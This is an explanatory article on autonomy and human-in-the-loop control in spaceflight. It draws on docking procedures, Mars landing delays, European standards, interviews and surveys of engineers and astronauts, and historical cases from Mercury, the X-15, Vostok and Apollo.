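# Why space professionals distrust autonomy, and whether keeping humans in the loop makes spaceflight safer

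## What do autonomy and "human in the loop" mean in spaceflight?

Every spacecraft flying today does some of its work without a person directing it. Software points antennas and switches from a failing pump to its spare, and on some craft it controls the whole journey from launch to landing. Astronauts aboard or controllers on Earth supervise that software, and many people who build and fly spacecraft want a person to be able to take over from it. Some of their colleagues reply that this ability adds little or no safety. The dispute depends on a few terms that the industry uses loosely.

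### The terms, on one docking approach

SpaceX's Dragon capsule carries astronauts to the International Space Station without anyone steering it. According to NASA's *Dragon Arrival*, after leaving its rocket the capsule fires its thrusters to raise its orbit, sets up a radio link with the station, measures its position relative to the station and moves in along the line of the docking port. On the way it crosses the approach ellipsoid, an imaginary boundary around the station for all arriving and departing craft, which measures four kilometres by two by two according to NASA's *Crew Dragon Exits Station's Approach Ellipsoid* (2020). The crew and SpaceX's controllers watch, and the crew can pilot the capsule if necessary, according to NASA's *SpaceX Spacecraft and Vehicle Guide* (2021).

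*Automation* means a machine carrying out a defined function without a human performing it, such as firing Dragon's thrusters during its approach. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines *autonomy* as a system's ability to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control", and adds that autonomy may use artificial intelligence but is not the same thing. According to a NASA presentation from the same year, autonomy involves self-direction, whereas automation needs command and control, such as a pre-planned set of instructions. A system can therefore be automated without being autonomous.

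Starliner, the capsule that Boeing built for the same job as Dragon, shows the difference between automatic and autonomous. If debris threatened its path, controllers could leave it coasting until the danger passed, and the onboard software would then calculate a new route to the station. A timer that fires the same thruster at the same second on every flight could not do that. The distinction is not sharp, though, and in its guide to Dragon, NASA calls the manoeuvres "automatic" and two sentences later says the capsule docks "autonomously".

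Definitions of autonomy differ on what a system must be independent of. In NASA's (2023) technical requirements for human rating (the agency's certification that a space system is fit to carry people), "autonomous" means independent of Earth. A crew flying a capsule by hand with no working radio would therefore count as autonomous. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* uses a simpler definition, a machine performing a task without human input. By that definition, the hand-flown capsule is not autonomous.

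With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Dragon's normal approach has humans on the loop. For Starliner's uncrewed test flight in 2019, controllers planned to put themselves in the loop at one point. According to *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021), an account by four NASA flight directors, the capsule would stop outside the Keep Out Sphere, a protected zone around the station, and go no closer until the ground sent a command to proceed. If nobody does anything, a capsule with humans on the loop goes ahead and docks, while one with humans in the loop waits.

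An *override* is a human action that takes precedence over what the automation is doing. Pressing a button to halt the approach is an override, but not *manual control*, in which the crew bypass the automation and directly command the craft's path and attitude (the direction it points). Douglas Hurley and Robert Behnken tested manual control on the first crewed Dragon flight, in May 2020, as a backup in case the autonomous docking system failed. Space Today reported that they paused 220 metres from the station and used the touchscreen to fire thrusters and move the capsule left and right, up and down, and forward and back.

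*Abort* has two meanings. In its human-rating requirements, NASA uses it for the forced early return of a crew to Earth. In docking, it usually means breaking off the approach, and the craft may well try again afterward. Neither kind of abort has to involve manual control. On Starliner, the crew, ground controllers or the software could start an emergency sequence, which the software then flew.

### Aboard or on the ground

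The person who can override an autonomous system may be an astronaut in space or a controller on Earth, and the two see different information. Both monitored the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed European cargo ship that docked with the station. Astronauts inside the station followed it on a video screen that also showed essential telemetry, the measurements a craft sends by radio. They could command HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE or ABORT, depending on the anomaly. Controllers saw more parameters, and the European Space Agency (ESA) notes that their flight director could interrupt the approach even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong. If something failed when the craft was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main task was to report it to the ground.

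Ground control also has more people. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, describe mission control as a safety net of deep and varied expertise that a crew of four cannot bring with them. Controllers can also repeat the spacecraft's calculations. For the Starliner test, they planned to run the raw sensor measurements of the station's position through separate navigation software to check that the capsule was heading where its own computers calculated.

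Because crews are on board, they can act without a radio link and know first-hand about trouble in the cabin. Dempsey and colleagues describe how Boeing follows this logic in handling emergencies during launch. If the cabin leaks, the commander decides whether to abort, or the ground directs the crew to do so, because the designers thought no automatic trigger was suitable for such a complex and risky step. If the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, sensors on the rocket start the abort, because a human would respond too late.

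In low Earth orbit, the ground is slow to respond mainly because controllers have to notice a problem, agree on what it is and get a command through, not because of the speed of light. During Starliner's 2019 test, interference made the satellite link intermittent, and the team could not get all its commands to the capsule before an engine burn began. The flight directors had prepared for an empty capsule with what they called a "three legged stool": onboard software would detect and handle faults, the ground would step in if the software did not, and the station's crew would command an abort if the capsule broke preset limits near them. Boeing changed the software for cases where the ground could not have responded in time, such as a computer failure close to the station. Adding people to monitor a machine helps only so much, because they find it hard to stay alert when it rarely fails.

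### Signal delay and the Mars landing

Farther out, most of the delay is the time a signal takes to travel at the speed of light. Wu and Vera give one-way delays of 1.3 seconds for the Moon and 22 minutes for Mars at its greatest distance. NASA JPL, which built the Perseverance rover, put the delay at 11 minutes 22 seconds for the rover's landing on 18 February 2021. The other delays in the table are the distance divided by the speed of light.

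| Where the craft is | Approximate signal path | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, straight down | 400 km | 0.001 s | 0.003 s |
| Low Earth orbit, through a high relay satellite | 72,000 km | 0.24 s | 0.5 s |
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars, at its closest | 55 million km | 3 min | 6 min |
| Mars, when Perseverance landed | 205 million km | 11 min 22 s | 22 min 44 s |
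| Mars, at its farthest | 400 million km | 22 min | 44 min |

A person on Earth can steer a slow machine on the Moon, as Soviet controllers did with two Lunokhod rovers in the 1970s, but cannot steer a Mars landing. Perseverance was due to hit the top of the atmosphere at about 19,500 kilometres per hour and come to rest on the surface some seven minutes later. News of its entry took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth, and by then the rover had already been on the ground for more than four minutes, as NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* also notes. An immediate reply from a controller would have reached the rover almost 16 minutes after it landed.

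Sending commands early would not have helped either. The parachute was due to open about 240 seconds after entry. A command timed for that moment had to leave Earth 7 minutes 22 seconds before entry. The newest data the controller had by then would have left the spacecraft 18 minutes 44 seconds before entry, when the craft was still attached to its cruise stage, the section that carried it from Earth. The controller could not have used that data to tell how the atmosphere would affect the craft.

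So the software chose when to open the parachute, using its own estimate of the distance to the target. Lower down, a camera photographed the ground, a computer worked out the rover's position to within about 40 metres in under ten seconds, and the main computer selected the safest landing site within reach. People had no control during the landing, but they had shaped it beforehand by choosing the crater, writing the software and planning course corrections on the way.

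### How people run a craft with nobody aboard

Most of the time, an uncrewed spacecraft follows instructions that people on the ground wrote, checked, and sent ahead of time. ECSS (2025), which writes common standards for European space projects, calls each message a telecommand. An onboard schedule stores the telecommands and, in its simplest form, releases each one at its assigned time. A series of these commands is a command sequence. During Perseverance's first months on Mars, its team planned to live by the Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than Earth's, to have revised instructions ready for the rover each morning.

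Sequences can also wait for events. On Starliner, the triggers included the distance to the station, the altitude and the time since an earlier action. This saves work but can also cause new kinds of errors. In one training simulation, controllers blocked a step that a failure had made unworkable. They did not realise that the commands after it were waiting for that step's trigger. With the trigger gone, those commands ran immediately, and the team had to undo settings meant for the capsule's return to Earth.

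This is why even a small software change needs checking. Changing a 0 to a 1 takes a moment, but Dempsey and colleagues explain that several people must confirm that the parameter and value are right, and that the changed software may then run for hours in a simulator. The station's controllers can generally make such an update within 24 hours, and Starliner's controllers sometimes needed one within four hours. An entirely new flight plan would normally take many months.

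ECSS grades how much of a mission the craft can execute by itself:

- **E1:** The ground controls the craft in real time, with a limited onboard capability for safety.
- **E2:** The craft carries out operations that the ground planned and stored aboard.
- **E3:** The craft adapts, with events aboard setting off its operations.
- **E4:** The craft receives goals and replans its own mission to meet them.

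Smith, Mott and Williams describe another scale in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, with ten levels based on whether the human or the computer monitors the situation, generates the options, picks one and carries it out. On any of these scales, a mission can be at different levels at different times. Software handled all of Perseverance's descent, while the science team on Earth decides where the rover should go next.

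A stored sequence doesn't help when a part breaks while the spacecraft is out of contact, so engineers add *fault protection*, onboard software that detects failures and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. It compares measurements with set limits, cuts off a unit that seems to have failed and, if possible, switches to a spare. ECSS forbids it to react to a single odd reading and calls for each failure to be handled at the lowest level capable of doing so, with the ground as the highest level.

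If the failure affects a function critical to the whole craft, the software commands *safe mode*. This state protects the spacecraft, keeps it in radio contact and can last far longer than ground controllers need to respond. Typically the craft stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that the craft be able to stay in safe mode for ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, a period when the Sun interferes with the radio signal.

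A spacecraft can enter safe mode autonomously, but ECSS requires that recovery take place under ground control, which puts a human in the loop. The ground can also switch off any individual autonomous function, including, as a last resort, the entry into safe mode. The same rules also guard against mistakes by controllers. A mission-critical action needs at least two separate commands, such as "arm" and then "fire", and no telecommand executed at the wrong time may lead to the loss of the mission.

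Safe mode works because a craft in open space can usually wait safely. A capsule a few metres from a docking port can at best stop or back away, and one falling through the Martian atmosphere can do neither.

### Trust and safety are separate questions

Whether people trust a system and whether their control over it makes it safer are separate questions that need different evidence. Interviews can show that astronauts and engineers are more comfortable when someone can take over. To learn whether taking over prevents losses, researchers have to examine flights, accidents and tests, and count the bad outcomes as well as the good. An override may save a craft from faulty software, but it may also be a *false intervention*, in which a human overrides automation that was behaving correctly and introduces a new danger.

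Smith and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that both too much and too little trust harm the joint work of humans and robots. A crew can distrust software that would have docked their spacecraft safely, or stop monitoring software that is about to fail.

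## What do space engineers and operators say about autonomy?

In November 2023, Smith and colleagues interviewed five people in the space robotics industry about how they decide what a spacecraft should do by itself. The interviewees worked for five different aerospace companies, from startups to large firms, and had about 5 to 25 years of experience. Their work had covered robots in orbit, planetary rovers and human spaceflight. Most had started as engineers and moved into project management or executive leadership, and only one had been a spacecraft operator.

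The interviews took place online and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewer gave each person NASA's definition of autonomy, then asked what determines how autonomous a new system will be, what the advantages and drawbacks are, and whether humans in the loop will stay useful as the technology improves. One author read all the transcripts, tagged passages with 30 codes and sorted the codes into three themes with 17 sub-themes. The themes cover the technical and human reasons for giving a machine more or less autonomy, the changes the five interviewees expected, and business matters, including cost and resistance to change. The paper identifies them only as P1 to P5.

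### Wanting to feel in control

P1 said people in the industry are used to humans in the loop and want to keep them there. P1 expected them to want the feeling that they could take over again, although in P1's view this "doesn't really offer anything" for safety. P1 called this "a perception problem, not a technology one". P3 also thought the hard part would be persuading people to see autonomy as an opportunity.

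One company had already let humans abort its system's operations so that people would trust the system more, although P1 said that an abort at the wrong time "could actually put the whole scenario at higher risk". To abort, a spacecraft working close to another has to fire its thrusters to get away, and a burn that moves it clear from one position may cause a collision from another.

P4 described giving astronauts work that the mission did not require. "We didn't really need humans there", P4 said, but it was right to give the crew things to do on a long mission "so that they felt involved". This is weak evidence of distrust, because P4 was talking about how the astronauts felt, and a crew can want something to do while trusting the software completely.

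### Distrust of the operators

The interviewees also distrusted human operators. P4 did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant", which most satellites cannot replace. P5 was wary of operators who had not yet developed a feel for movement in space, which is often the opposite of what a driver or pilot would expect. For example, a craft that fires its thrusters to catch up with a target ahead of it in the same orbit climbs into a higher, slower orbit and falls behind. Other worries were that a person under pressure would send a risky command, or one that left the autonomous system unable to continue.

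Yet P4 also said that "humans will always be needed in the loop", because people can sometimes grasp a whole situation better than a computer. P2 expected the machine to do the routine work and a human to get involved if it had to abort. Even P1 thought it worth having a person check a satellite's sensor reports against what the ground can verify. P1's two remarks are compatible if P1 objects to people seizing control, but not to people checking the machine's information before it takes an important step.

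P4 was also concerned that many people in the space community have "a false sense of security" about autonomy. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), research on automation links such overtrust to severe drops in performance when the automatic aid is faulty.

### Reasons that have little to do with trust

A company may keep humans in the loop because autonomy is too expensive or because the spacecraft's computer is too weak. P1 said little high-performance computing hardware was available for use in space, so people had to make some of the complex decisions. P3's company planned to rely heavily on human control for the first mission of a new technology, then use the data from that mission to build autonomy for later ones.

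P5 was the most sceptical that autonomy was worth its cost: "The problem with autonomy is you're spending $100 to save a nickel." P5 said that fear of overruns on very expensive missions creates pressure to keep autonomy to a minimum, and called humans "the cheapest computers that we have". P1 disagreed, arguing that a company that wants people on standby has to hire and train them for something that rarely happens, and that autonomy built now would pay for itself many times over. The interviewees mostly agreed that autonomy makes financial sense for large fleets and for missions that can tolerate more risk, but several doubted that it was worth developing for a single spacecraft.

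Sometimes autonomy is the only option. P5 described a mission with a signal delay of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes. P2 gave the example of electric engines, which produce very little thrust. Software can project the craft's path far ahead and make fine corrections before an operator has understood what is happening.

It is therefore hard to tell from a spacecraft's design whether its engineers distrust autonomy. They may leave a decision to ground control because they doubt the software, or because they have no money to write it.

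### What five interviews can support

Five interviews can show that some people in the industry hold a view and how they explain it, but not how common the view is, especially when the participants volunteered through online professional channels. One author did all the coding, so there is also no check on whether another reader would have found the same themes.

A bigger problem for the question of trust is that P1 was describing colleagues who supposedly want to feel in control. Those colleagues were not there to give their own reasons, and some may have watched software fail. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants were engineers and managers who make decisions about these systems, and they recommend that future studies include more operators.

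*LLMSat* (2024), a proposal for a spacecraft run by a language model, makes much the same complaint as P1. Citing an earlier source, it says that the space industry has historically avoided automation for cultural and political reasons, and that scientists doubt advanced automation would meet their objectives. Such accounts may be accurate, but they come from people who develop autonomy and have an interest in how others see it.

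P1's statement about safety is also an opinion, and none of the sample questions in the paper is about cases where an override saved or harmed a spacecraft. P1 also spoke about satellite servicing, so the remark may well concern uncrewed spacecraft, and it could be right about those but wrong about a crewed capsule.

Based on the interviews, Smith and colleagues nevertheless recommend that humans stay on as supervisors but intervene directly only where necessary, and that software check human decisions made under stress or in a hurry. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024), which reports preliminary results from the same five interviews, concludes that it can be important for people to keep control, so that they feel involved and trust their tools, "even if this increases the risk of human error". This is a contestable value judgment,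 and the interviews did not measure the extra risk or the trust that a company would gain by accepting it.

### The people who operate Mars rovers

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten members of the teams that operate the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance, for about ten hours in total. Nine worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Four had worked only on Curiosity and six on both rovers, and the researchers classed seven as veterans. They counted a pattern as a finding only if it appeared in more than three people's experiences.

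Although the paper's subtitle mentions "operational trust", most of the paper is about how the rover's scientists and engineers work with each other. Scientists start with a plan for the next two or three months, then narrow it to the next few Martian days and finally to a list of activities for a single day. One scientist may want a picture of a particular rock while another wants to use the same power for something else. Engineers simulate what the rover can safely do, and the two groups negotiate before anyone writes the commands.

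Chan and colleagues identified 14 functions that people perform to make this work, and grouped them into three themes:

| What people do | Share of the quotations |
|---|---|
| Keep everybody's knowledge of the mission up to date | 28% |
| Translate between scientists and engineers, and broker compromises | 40% |
| Keep the team to its priorities, limits and deadlines | 31% |

The missions did not create specific jobs for this work until months after operations began, when the need for better coordination became obvious. One interviewee said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication".

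This matters for autonomy because a craft that plans its own mission needs goals, and the rover teams start the day without a complete set. Scientists work out what they want as they see new data and argue about the options. Chan and colleagues therefore object to the assumption, common among developers of planning software, that operators can state their intentions perfectly in advance. An operator might fully trust a rover to follow instructions and still hesitate to delegate because nobody has decided what the instructions should be. P1's explanation, that people want the feeling of control, doesn't account for this reason to hesitate.

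The paper predicts, but does not test, that operators will trust a system more if it analyses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes account of the wider mission. It also notes that a Mars rover is a hard case. A person can take over an autonomous car at any time, a doctor can confirm a computer's diagnosis, and a robot vacuum cleaner can make mistakes without much harm. A rover's operators have none of these advantages, because they cannot confirm anything in real time.

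### A survey of astronauts

The largest recent survey of crews is from Anderson's doctoral research, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026). Anderson sent it to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Between 11 June and 29 July 2025, 27 people started the survey and 25 finished it. Of the 27, 17 were analog astronauts and eight had flown in space.

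None of the participants preferred AI that makes decisions entirely on its own. Sixteen wanted AI to collaborate with humans, and 14 wanted humans to lead and use AI as a tool. Some evidently chose both. Nearly all wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times.

Anderson also asked about four situations: managing life support, doing routine checks, repairing a failed carbon dioxide scrubber, and responding to a micrometeorite that has punctured the cabin. Respondents most often wanted AI to be an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, though answers varied with the situation. They demanded more reliability as the danger grew, and in one scenario 92% wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. They would accept more risk of failure in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation.

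The potential users surveyed want to be able to take back control. The survey does not show whether this would make them safer. Its questions were also about AI, which is narrower than automation. Someone willing to ride a capsule that docks itself with conventional software may not want a language model deciding how to repair the air supply.

Anderson gives a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but the formula assumes a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers. Anderson acknowledges that people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey questions were also developed from a framework in the dissertation under which there must always be a mechanism for manual override. That does not invalidate the answers, but a survey by someone who started from the opposite view would be a useful comparison.

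The written comments are in some ways more informative than the percentages because they give reasons. One respondent argued that all automation is bound to contain errors because humans write it, so the crew must be able to see what it is doing and take over. Another doubted that anyone could anticipate everything the first travellers to Mars would encounter. A third complained that current AI confidently states falsehoods, and said a human crewmate who did so would lose their place on the flight.

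Others were more open to giving up control. One would be more comfortable with an AI that had beaten human performance, even if it could not explain every decision. Another pointed to autonomous technologies that once made people nervous and are now "safer than if humans intervened", and thought people could slowly come to trust AI in the same way. A third would tolerate a higher risk of the AI failing if a person had time to step in before a wrong action did permanent damage, but would want a more reliable AI where the damage would come too quickly for that.

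### The public argument in 2026

In February 2026, SatNews (2026) reported on a panel of engineers and operators in Mountain View, California, who agreed that humans react too slowly to manage today's crowded orbits. In May, Warfield (2026) wrote that vendors at a European small-satellite conference had brought products already in use, whereas earlier meetings had featured demonstrations. The questions there, according to Warfield, were "Where does the human stop being in the loop" and how to trust the machine beyond that point. Agreement at conferences is weak evidence of opinion across the industry, since organisers choose the speakers and vendors come to sell.

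Halliwell made the case for AI-run fleets at greater length in *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations (op-ed)*, published on Space.com in August. Halliwell is a partner in a firm that invests in space companies and used to be chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES. Halliwell writes that one company may run thousands of satellites, and that even a medium-sized fleet can receive dozens of warnings a day that another object will pass close by. A satellite in low orbit is in contact with a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time, so waiting for a human to notice a problem and approve a response can take hours. Halliwell also cites a test in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory let a neural network control a satellite's orientation without a human in the loop.

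*AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Tremper, 2026), published in Science News in July, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to guide human travellers safely through the unknown. The magazine's newsletter for investors, *Space tech* (Science News, 2026), took up the argument in August. It recommends that AI do the heavy computation while human experts remain "the ultimate decision makers", because AI models struggle with unprecedented events and a mistake in space can be fatal. The newsletter gives no figures on how well AI or people have coped with such events. It also notes that NASA already uses autonomy routinely, such as to help rovers drive around obstacles.

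These writers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Halliwell writes about large fleets of uncrewed satellites, and Tremper about crewed spacecraft. Halliwell also does not want to remove humans altogether. The original Space.com headline was that AI was ready to run spacecraft, but on 7 August the site replaced the piece with a heavily revised version, in which operators still set the rules and "can step in when something looks wrong". But Halliwell also writes that no ground team can watch so many satellites in real time. For most of a fleet, then, operators will know that something looks wrong only if the software flags it.

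## How did astronauts come to expect manual control?

For Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space, NASA chose its first astronauts from among military test pilots and launched them on rockets designed as missiles. Pilots and missile engineers had different ideas about the role of a person aboard. Joachim Kuettner, who led the Army's effort to make its Redstone rocket safe enough to carry someone, knew both professions, having tested a piloted version of the V-1 flying bomb in 1944. *Man-Rating the Machines*, a chapter of NASA's history of the project, includes Kuettner's comparison of the two. In aviation, Kuettner wrote, the pilot is part of the machine, and the pilot's decisions probably contribute most to the pilot's own safety. Missile designers had to build automatic controls and had no reason to save the payload if the rocket failed.

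### Passenger or pilot in Mercury

The Mercury capsule had to be able to fly itself, because NASA planned to send it up empty and with chimpanzees first, and doctors did not yet know how well a person could work in weightlessness. The Army's rocket engineers called the astronaut an "occupant" or "passenger". They trusted their rocket less than NASA's team did, so they wanted the safety equipment to be automatic wherever possible. One of them, Fred Brandner, proposed sensors for the rocket's attitude and rate of turn, its electrical supply, and the pressure in its engine. If any reading went outside its limits, the capsule would separate and come down by parachute without waiting for the astronaut. Boeing made a similar choice for Starliner's launch aborts some sixty years later.

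In orbit, an astronaut could use a Mercury capsule's hand controller to change the direction the capsule pointed, but not its path. The direction mattered most before re-entry, when the braking rockets had to fire against the direction of travel. If the capsule pointed the wrong way, the burn might not slow it enough, or might bring it down far from the recovery ships. An automatic system normally kept the capsule pointed correctly, but the astronaut could take over its thrusters through electrical switches, or use a separate set with its own fuel and mechanical linkages.

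Test pilots were used to controlling much more than this. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *Who were America's first astronauts?*, pilots such as Chuck Yeager called the astronauts "spam in a can". The astronauts lobbied for a larger window and manual re-entry controls, and got both. NASA had given each of them an engineering specialty, which put them in a good position to argue for these changes. Virgil Grissom became the group's expert on the automatic and manual attitude controls, according to *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, another part of the Mercury history.

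The astronauts also had allies among the engineers. Members of the team running Mercury argued at length over whether the astronaut should be "in the loop" or "out of the loop" for particular tasks. Most came from aeronautical research, and *Man-Rating the Machines* records that they usually voted for as active an astronaut as possible. Homer Boushey, an Air Force general, argued from experience with high-speed aircraft that piloted craft returned research data more effectively and more cheaply, and that reliability alone would justify the cost of having a human aboard. But John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a pioneer of communications satellites, thought the surest way to ruin a flight was "a skilled space pilot with his hands itching for the controls".

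The pilots won authority as well as equipment. *Management Learns Its Limits*, also from the Mercury history, quotes an operating rule that required every command from the ground to go through the astronaut or have his agreement, as long as he was conscious. NASA settled much of this before anyone had flown in space, so the case for an active pilot had to rest on experience with aircraft.

### Counting what the X-15 pilots saved

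The closest thing to a piloted spacecraft at the time was the X-15, a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to altitude and released. Its pilot flew it to the edge of space and glided back to land on a dry lake bed. In November 1961 Robert Nagel, an engineer at the Air Force Flight Test Center, presented a count of how often the pilot and the backup systems had saved a flight. In his paper, included in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961), Nagel wrote that the value of pilots in future space vehicles was highly controversial and that people were arguing about it largely from intuition.

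Nagel reviewed every problem on the X-15's first 76 flights, however minor it seemed, using pilots' reports, failure records and engineers' notebooks. The bomber released the X-15 on 44 of those flights, the team called off the launch in the air on 30, and no launch was planned on the other two. For each problem, Nagel recorded what the pilot or the redundant equipment (duplicate systems, emergency backups and fail-safe devices) did about it, then asked what would have happened without them. When the answer was uncertain, Nagel gave the incident a fractional weight. Nagel gave the pilot no credit for catching a fault that something else would have caught.

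| Version of the X-15 | Launches in 74 attempts | Successful missions | Aircraft lost after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and redundancy (actual) | 44 | 43 | 0 |
| Pilot only | 36 | 24 | 14 |
| Redundancy only | 34 | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 32 | 19 | 19 |

The last column assumes that all 44 flights launched. Without a pilot or backups, other faults would have stopped six of the 19 doomed flights before release, leaving 13 crashes.

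The number of aircraft a pilot saves depends on whether the X-15 has backups, so these figures don't support crediting pilots alone with saving 13 or 19. Without backups, adding a pilot prevents five losses (from 19 to 14). With backups, adding a pilot prevents 18. Backups without a pilot prevent only one. In 13 of the 19 cases the aircraft needed both, because a spare is useless unless someone or something notices the fault and switches to it, and a pilot who notices a fault can do little without a spare.

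Nagel favored automation in one respect by assuming that the guidance and control equipment replacing the pilot would never fail. But he also assumed that nobody would redesign the rest of the aircraft. The X-15's designers expected a pilot to operate the backups, so they had less reason to automate them. Removing the pilot from that design shows how much the design depended on having one. Engineers who set out to build an uncrewed X-15 would have automated at least some of the switching, and we can't tell from the table how many of the 18 aircraft they would have lost. Nagel would probably reply that designers can seldom provide for more than one malfunction at a time, and that the X-15 often had several.

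Nagel compared the results with a Boeing study of the first 60 flights of its Bomarc missile, which had no pilot and few backups. Boeing estimated how those flights would have gone with a pilot and redundant systems. The actual Bomarc succeeded on 43% of its missions, the same share Nagel estimated for an X-15 without a pilot or redundancy. Boeing estimated that adding both to the Bomarc would have raised its success rate to 97%, close to the real X-15's 98%. The results agree closely, but the two teams had discussed their ground rules beforehand, and both had to guess how flights that never happened would have ended.

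Nagel also counted the flights lost because of the pilot or redundancy, which contributed to 16 of the 30 cancelled launches. Nagel excluded ten of these because they also had another serious problem, leaving six lost missions, against 24 that had succeeded because of the pilot and redundancy. Another paper in the same NASA volume describes how people could lose a flight even when nothing had failed. Shortly before a launch, the pilot of an escort aircraft reported peroxide coming out of a drain. The team shut down the X-15's auxiliary power unit, restarted it out of sequence, felt "serious vibrations" and cancelled the launch. The leak was actually a small, harmless one of liquid oxygen, and the vibration was apparently rough air.

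A later analysis, *Man's Reliability in the X-15 Aerospace System* (Wilson and Gaffney, 1964), counted more of the human errors. It found that unplanned actions by the pilot almost doubled the number of flights completed. It also found that the team preparing the launches, which included the pilot, made ten additional launches possible by overcoming malfunctions, while team errors made 13 missions unsuccessful. Maintenance crews caused another six failures in 164 attempts. Both studies ended before the X-15's one fatal accident, in November 1967, when Michael Adams lost control after an electrical disturbance disrupted the aircraft's systems and instruments.

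The X-15 pilots wanted some automation as well as manual control. At the 1961 conference Joseph Walker, one of NASA's test pilots, complained that they had asked for a duplicate of the system that automatically damped the aircraft's motions and had not received it. Without damping in roll and yaw, the X-15 was extremely hard to control with its nose high, so planners had to limit its altitude. Neil Armstrong, another of the small group of X-15 pilots, co-wrote a paper for the conference on a new automatic control system. Walker accepted that future spacecraft would need much automatic equipment, and electrical signals instead of a direct mechanical link to the controls. But pilots held that a vehicle "should be capable of manual operation" and carry its main information on board in case the radio failed. Walker also thought it was easier to teach an experienced pilot navigation and astronomy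 than to turn a scientist into a capable crew member.

### Vostok's locked controls

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit with his manual controls locked. An onboard program and commands from the ground controlled his spacecraft, Vostok, throughout its single orbit. To unlock the controls, Gagarin would have had to enter a code, 1-2-5, on a keypad. The designers put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. They feared that weightlessness might disturb a cosmonaut's mind, and reasoned that one who could open the envelope and enter the code was still fit to fly. Several colleagues thought this unwise and told Gagarin the code before launch.

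Gagarin could have used the locked manual control to return home. Through an optical sight in the floor, a cosmonaut could watch the ground pass beneath, turn the craft until it lined up with the direction of travel, and fire the braking engine. Gherman Titov tried the manual attitude control on the next flight, in August 1961.

The historian Slava Gerovitch has studied why Soviet engineers and cosmonauts disagreed about manual control. According to *Human and Robotic Exploration*, which introduces Gerovitch's essay, the engineers often saw the person on board as a "weak link" in the control system and tried to reduce that person's role drastically, while the pilots wanted a larger role. Automation gave the craft's designers more control over the flight. Gerovitch treats the dispute partly as a technical question of whether machines perform control functions better than people, and partly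 as a negotiation between professional groups over their place in the programme.

That helps explain why two countries facing the same medical unknowns made such different choices. In Mercury, ground controllers needed the astronaut's agreement to send a command, while a Vostok cosmonaut needed a numeric code from the designers to take control. NASA required its candidates to have graduated from a test-pilot school and flown at least 1,500 hours, and it put them to work with engineers who had spent their careers on aircraft. Gagarin was a young fighter pilot with a few hundred hours of flying. Vostok's designers also wanted to use much the same craft as an uncrewed spy satellite, so it had to work without a pilot anyway.

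Vostok and Mercury did not settle who was right. Each carried six people into space, one at a time, and all twelve came home, though some Mercury astronauts needed their manual controls when automatic equipment failed. The Americans continued to give their crews more control than the Soviets did. Armstrong made the first docking in orbit by hand in March 1966, on Gemini 8, while the first Soviet docking, in October 1967, joined two uncrewed craft.

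### How Apollo divided the landing

By the time NASA was preparing to land on the Moon, there were more options than control by a pilot or control by a machine. *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019) describes the numbered programs that the lunar module's computer ran in sequence. The commander could choose among three of them for the last part of the descent.

| Program | Part of the descent | What the computer did | What the commander did |
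|---|---|---|---|
| P63 | Braking, from about 15 km up | Steered and ran the engine | Monitored |
| P64 | Approach, from about 2.2 km | Steered and ran the engine | Could move the landing target |
| P65 | Automatic landing | Steered and ran the engine | Monitored |
| P66 | Landing with shared control | Ran the engine to hold the chosen descent rate | Tilted the craft and chose the descent rate |
| P67 | Manual landing | Helped hold the craft's attitude | Tilted the craft and ran the engine |

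P63 slowed the craft from about 1,700 metres per second to about 140. For most of this phase its engine pointed forward, and the crew could see little of the ground ahead. In P64 the craft pitched upright so that the commander could see the landing site through a window with a scale etched on each of its two panes. The other astronaut read out an angle from the computer, and the commander lined up the two scales and looked along that angle to see where the computer was steering the craft. Pushing the hand controller forward, back or sideways moved the target in that direction. The computer then flew the craft to a point about 30 metres above the target.

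If the commander did nothing more, P65 took over, removed the remaining sideways motion and lowered the craft at about 0.9 metres per second until it touched down. To enter P66 instead, the commander switched the attitude control from automatic to "hold" and clicked a small switch. After that, the commander could not return to P65, and each further click changed the descent rate by 0.3 metres per second.

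P66 left the engine to the computer because the thrust needed for a steady descent kept changing. The lunar module had one large engine pointing down, so the commander moved sideways by tilting the whole craft. If θ is the tilt from vertical, T the thrust, m the mass and g lunar gravity, a steady descent requires T cos θ = mg, and the sideways acceleration is g tan θ. A tilt of 10 degrees gives about 0.29 metres per second squared, but it also requires about 1.5% more thrust, or the craft begins to fall faster. The required thrust also drops as the engine burns propellant and m shrinks. In P67 the commander had to correct for all of this while looking for somewhere to land. Simulations before Apollo 11 showed that this was too much work, and NASA gave up the idea.

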